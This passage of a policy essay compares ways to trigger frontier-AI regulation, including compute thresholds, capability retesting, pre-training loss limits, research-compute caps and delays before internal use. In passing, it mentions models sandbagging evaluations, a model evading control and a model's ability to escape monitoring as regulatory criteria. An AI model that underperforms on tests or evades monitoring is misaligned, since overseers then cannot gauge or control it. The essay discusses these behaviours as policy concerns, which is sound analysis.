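| Danger starts at 10^26 FLOP | 90 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Danger starts at 10^28 FLOP | 90 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The results differ by a factor of about 100, and changing two assumptions together would widen the range further. The yearly rate is especially uncertain. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, found that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The index reflects more compute as well as better algorithms, but if algorithmic progress itself became twice as fast, the yearly gain would rise from 3× to 9×, and the threshold would fall to 1.2 × 10^24.

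The formula can also count the same improvement twice, because estimates of algorithmic progress already include some of the benefit of reasoning training. If *E* includes the same factor of 3, the correct divisor is 30 and the threshold is 3.3 × 10^25. The margin is also too wide if the regulator took *D* from tests of a model that already had good agent software, since *D* should describe a model without such software.

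A single low threshold is too strict at the start of the period. Better algorithms help only with models not yet trained, so the threshold for a model finished today needs a margin only for enhancements, which puts it at 10^26. It should fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and reach 1.1 × 10^25 only after two. A law could set such a schedule in advance and spare some developers two years of needless duties, but lawmakers would still have to guess how fast the threshold should fall.

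Falling compute prices are a reason to raise the threshold rather than lower it. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article written after the veto of California's SB 1047, argues that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more start-ups unless lawmakers raise it. But a higher threshold misses small models that have become as capable as older large ones. SB 1047 had dealt with the first problem by covering only training runs that both exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. If the price of compute halves, $100 million buys twice as many FLOP, so the effective threshold rises automatically, whereas a regulator worried about danger would want it to fall.

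### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic wants Congress to use the lower number. In a policy framework published in June 2026, it called for government authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been showing to lawmakers. The bill classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

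David Sacks replied that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument on 30 November that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundred times below the leading models, and that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of complying more easily than smaller rivals.

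The hundredfold gap can apply only to the largest models, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sacks's argument is stronger for smaller firms, because many start-ups can raise the money for a 10^25 FLOP training run. Even the higher threshold will soon cover many models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

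How much this matters depends on what the law requires of a company that exceeds the compute threshold. A start-up could fill in a form and run a standard set of tests in a few days, but paying for a yearly outside audit might be a serious burden. Lawmakers can also combine the threshold with a condition on company size, as California does, which would answer most of Sacks's objection.

### Counting more of the computation

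Other lawmakers could copy California and count the compute a developer uses for its own post-training toward the threshold, but this does little to catch post-training that adds unusually large capability gains for the compute it uses. The reasoning training behind o1, for example, would barely have raised the total.

Inference compute is harder to include in a trigger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments had largely built their rules on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning. Ord expects training thresholds to become less useful if performance depends more on inference.

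A regulator could try to convert inference compute into training compute. Ord cites an estimate that 100 times the usual inference compute is equivalent to between 9 and 100 times the pre-training compute. With that much inference compute, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as anything from 1.8 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so whether it exceeded California's threshold would depend on the conversion rate the regulator chose. The rate also differs between tasks.

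A simpler option is to place a duty on the service. A company that lets a customer use more than a set amount of compute on one task could be required to test the model at that level first and to check what the customer is doing. This needs no conversion, and the company already has the usage records. But it would not cover people who run downloaded models on their own chips, and most of the heavy users it covered would be doing harmless work, such as checking software.

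Regulators would also have to find all the computation. Hyperdimensional points out that developers are learning to spread one training run over several data centres. If rules require a chip-rental company to identify any customer who rents enough chips for a large run, a developer could evade them by dividing the run among three or four companies and staying below the limit at each. Hyperdimensional doubts that developers will ever train leading models on thousands of scattered machines, and large companies have little reason to hide, so the problem is mainly how to catch developers who want to work in secret.

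### Looking at the company instead of the model

A trigger can depend on the developer's revenue, as California's heaviest duties do, or on its spending on AI research. The table applies three possible triggers to four invented developers, and the figure for research spending is also invented.

| Developer | A model above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | AI research spending above $1 billion |
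|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company whose best model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| New company with rich investors, no product and a model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supermarket chain that trains a model to forecast demand | No | Yes | No |
| Small laboratory that spends $2 million on a model that learns from a larger one | No | No | No |

A trigger based on research spending handles these cases best. It covers the efficient company, whose experiments and unreleased models can be dangerous even if no single training run is very large, and it excludes the supermarket. But revenue is easier to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. A company could label part of its research as product development or move it to a subsidiary, so a spending trigger would need its own accounting rules.

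How lawmakers combine the conditions matters as much as which ones they choose. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies that have both a frontier model and high revenue. The large company in the first row and the new company in the second each fail one condition, so the new company would not have those duties, and the large company would have them only if it had trained another model above 10^26 FLOP. If either condition were enough, the law would cover both companies, but also the supermarket.

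None of these triggers covers small laboratories. New York's original clause on distilled models came closest. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced that clause and a $100 million minimum for computing costs with California's wording, which Illinois and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also follow. States benefit from shared rules because a company can comply with all of them at once, but the shared wording also leaves the same gap in each state's rules.

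### Testing capability, and testing again

The Center for Data Innovation worries that fixed numerical thresholds cover some models needlessly and miss others. It proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, to define frontier models by dangerous capabilities instead and to update the definition regularly. The EU's AI Act already does part of this, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

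Such a trigger would treat two equally dangerous models alike, however their developers trained them. It would also exempt a large but harmless model from the stricter duties. But a compute or company threshold is still useful for deciding which models to test and for requiring protection against theft, which has to begin before there is anything to test.

A test on the day of release also misses later enhancements, so the law would have to require retesting. If improvements are equally likely to appear at any time and tests are six months apart, an improvement goes unnoticed for three months on average. Monthly tests would cut this to about two weeks, at six times the cost. The law could also require a new test after certain events, such as the developer greatly raising the limit on thinking time or users publishing agent software that works much better than the tested version. For model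 M, the programmer's software in month 8 would have been such an event.

Good testing needs scarce skills, and even the British testers who looked for sandbagging misjudged most of their models. The law also has to specify who may test and who pays. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a company and its frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

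Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set such standards or decide what counts as a safe model. Since it would also override state laws such as SB 53, only Congress could strengthen the rules, which is a serious flaw in a field where new techniques appear every few months.

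It would also be hard to stop a model. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. A latent capability could hardly meet this standard, because nobody can show a risk is imminent before the capability appears. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

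In November 2026, California's advisers recommended stricter rules, including baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California, companies would also have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state has recently passed laws on independent verification organisations and on a register of AI auditors, which should help it find testers. The recommendations are not yet law, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state rules on frontier AI.

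Testing at every stage comes closest to covering the enhancement delay. Applying it fully to every small company would be expensive, so its cost will depend on how much the baseline standards require of a firm with a harmless product.

A capability trigger can also rest on a forecast, as Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research did in November. The day before, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold itself (discussed in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner 2026). Forecasting is a practical way to allow for latent capability because precautions can begin before any model meets the threshold. But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations of its own unreleased models, and a company that wanted to avoid the required precautions could lower its forecasts.

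### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity*, a measure that lies between compute and capability. It describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower values are better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *pre-training loss*.

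*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that better prediction drives most advances in AI, and includes OpenAI's loss figures. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

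A limit on loss has a clear advantage over one on training compute because it needs no allowance for algorithmic progress that reduces the compute used in pre-training. If a developer finds a way to pre-train the same model with a third of the FLOP, the loss stays the same. A loss limit also applies before anyone knows which dangerous abilities to test for. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's post the most important thing it had published in a while, and that Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed loss as a natural measure for such limits.

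On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic that Pachocki's article was a valuable contribution, but objected that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Four OpenAI models show the problem. The figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, and the capability scores from an index that Anthropic compiles. The last column adds a hypothetical limit of 0.90.

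| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score | Allowed under a limit of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

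Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade a limit by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If the limit held, he thinks companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give a model aims its developer didn't intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

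A loss limit would miss more progress in some periods than in others. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all its progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A limit set in 2023 would have slowed the company very little. From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss fell quickly again, so a limit set in 2026 would have more effect. Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve could partly reflect how the company measured it, which Mowshowitz doubts but accepts is possible.

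Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the gap using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He estimated how their scores on Epoch AI's index depended on loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best scores of such models rose by 13.3. The ratio is 52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly. With pre-training capped, companies would probably push harder on everything else, so the real effect could be smaller.

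Measuring loss fairly is difficult but not hopeless. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference.

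A better formula alone would not prevent deliberate evasion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones would require auditors to read the training code and perhaps train the model further to see what it could do. Larsen et al. believe a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts for testing every company's models.

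Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do some good. Their main worry is an *overhang*, meaning progress that a limit holds back but a company could later use all at once. During a pause in pre-training, researchers would keep finding better methods. If the companies then lifted the limit, or one of them broke it or had its methods stolen, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. They would therefore limit research on better pre-training methods too. They also suspect that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then improve AI despite the limit.

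Kaplan's alternative is to track together a model's capability after all its training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. It also brings back the elicitation problem, because a score after training is again only a lower bound on what the model can do. Loss and capability tests miss different things, so a limit that applies when either one crosses its threshold would be harder to evade than one based on loss alone.

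### Limits on research computing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its chips that a company can use to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, the limit cuts this work from 66% to 20% of the company's compute. Much of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which then takes up 51% of the total.

The company would log every job on its chips, including the person or program that started it, the hours used and the model or data involved. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that could not. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report.

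This would count experiments, reinforcement learning, writing training data, and the AI agents that do research inside the company. California's threshold leaves out nearly all of these. It would not stop anyone from improving a model that has already been released.

Classification is the weak point, because a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably may both serve safety and make the model more useful. Dean and Larsen would count such a project as capability work, but they admit that they have no sharp definition. They also say that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, for instance by renting chips elsewhere, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

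A limit on the share also loosens as the company grows. If its total compute increases 3.3-fold, 20% of the new total equals 66% of the old one. Since large AI companies have been adding chips quickly, a limit meant to last more than a year or two would have to cap the absolute amount or keep lowering the share.

Anthropic has shown some interest in this kind of measurement, though publishing a figure is a much smaller commitment than accepting a limit on it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its agents. The company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to that of its own risk staff. It also intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes'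 *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### A delay before the company uses its own model

A rule could also require a company to wait before using a new model for its own research. This would address the risk that begins earliest, since staff normally have a model months before the public does. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did. With a six-month delay, researchers would always be using the previous model, so research would run at two thirds of the speed the newest one would allow. Research would still accelerate, but each speedup would come six months later.

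Dean and Larsen suggest that the logs for their compute limit could also verify such a delay, because they record which model ran each job. But a delay creates its own overhang, because the better model already exists and a company that dropped the rule, or a thief who stole the weights, could use it immediately.

A delay helps only if people use it to look for latent capabilities. If M's developer had withheld the model for six months without testing it, outsiders would probably have discovered its hidden ability six months later than they did. If the developer had given outside specialists access during those months, they might have written the agent software while the developer could still hold M back.

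California's advisers have gone further and recommended that the state have the power to cap the development and use of *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. A company whose models do 90% of the research could put one person in charge of each project and claim that the definition doesn't cover it. Limits on compute or internal use would be easier to enforce, because they refer to things an auditor can count.

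### Waiting for evidence of harm

Some people would rather not set triggers in advance. Hyperdimensional accepts compute thresholds as a temporary way to get a few large companies to talk to the government, but argues that anything stricter will soon be out of date and may lead developers to hide their work. It recommends that governments build the institutions and skills to handle powerful AI, instead of assuming that they can control who develops it.

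Ziosi and colleagues describe the difficulty as an evidence dilemma. Writing rules too early may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a partial solution because it requires companies to disclose risk information that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. That information can be incomplete, however. For example, OpenAI had no duty to report the July break-in at Hugging Face.

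The case for waiting is strongest where harm builds up slowly. If AI starts to reduce employment among office clerks, statistics will show it while most clerks still have jobs, and a government can respond as it learns more. A mistaken rule could deprive people of useful products for years.

Waiting for clear evidence works much less well for an attack that needs only one capable user, because the first such evidence may be the attack itself. By then, it is too late to recall any downloaded weights. Anthropic's standard of imminent risk has a similar problem, since it would allow action before a disaster but probably not long before. Lawmakers who want to wait could reasonably do so for broad economic effects while still requiring tests of whether models help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

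### How the designs compare

| Design | Dangers it misses | Needless coverage | Verification | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Later enhancements; small models that learned from large ones | Grows as chips get cheaper | Fairly easy | Slow where legislators set the number |
| Counting inference compute | Use on private chips | Heavy users with harmless tasks | Hard outside large services | Conversion rates soon go out of date |
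| Company revenue or research spending | Small laboratories | Large firms with harmless models | Easy for revenue, harder for research | Seldom necessary |
| Repeated capability tests | Abilities that testers don't suspect or can't bring out | Low after the first test | Needs scarce experts | Fast if an agency can change the tests |
| Loss limit | Reinforcement learning, tools, longer thinking | Models with strong pre-training and little else | Possible with shared texts and auditors | Fast if companies agree |
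| Research-compute limit | Enhancements outside the company | Safety work that also helps capabilities | Needs constant auditing | Fast, with frequent reports |
| Delay before internal use | Abilities found after the delay | Harmless new models | Possible from usage logs | Fast |
| Waiting for harm | The first serious incident | Almost none | Easy afterwards | Only after events |

Only repeated testing responds directly to a new ability in an old model. Even if M had been below every compute threshold, with a small developer and an unremarkable loss, retesting it with the programmer's software would have shown that it could find serious flaws. The other designs help decide who must run such tests and how much time they have.

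The cheapest arrangement would probably require developers that exceed a fairly low compute threshold, or spend heavily on AI research, to test their models and report the results. Costly duties, such as outside audits and strict security, would depend on what the tests found or could not rule out. Setting the threshold somewhat too low would do little damage, because a start-up with a harmless model would pay for little more than one round of tests. An agency would need the power to change the threshold and the tests without a new law. The EU has largely given its Commission this power, while Anthropic's draft would withhold it from the Commerce Department.

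Limits on loss, research compute and internal use are meant instead to slow the leading companies until safety methods catch up. They depend on those companies, or their governments, jointly agreeing to them. A company that accepted such a limit alone would lose ground to its rivals without much delaying the first dangerous model.
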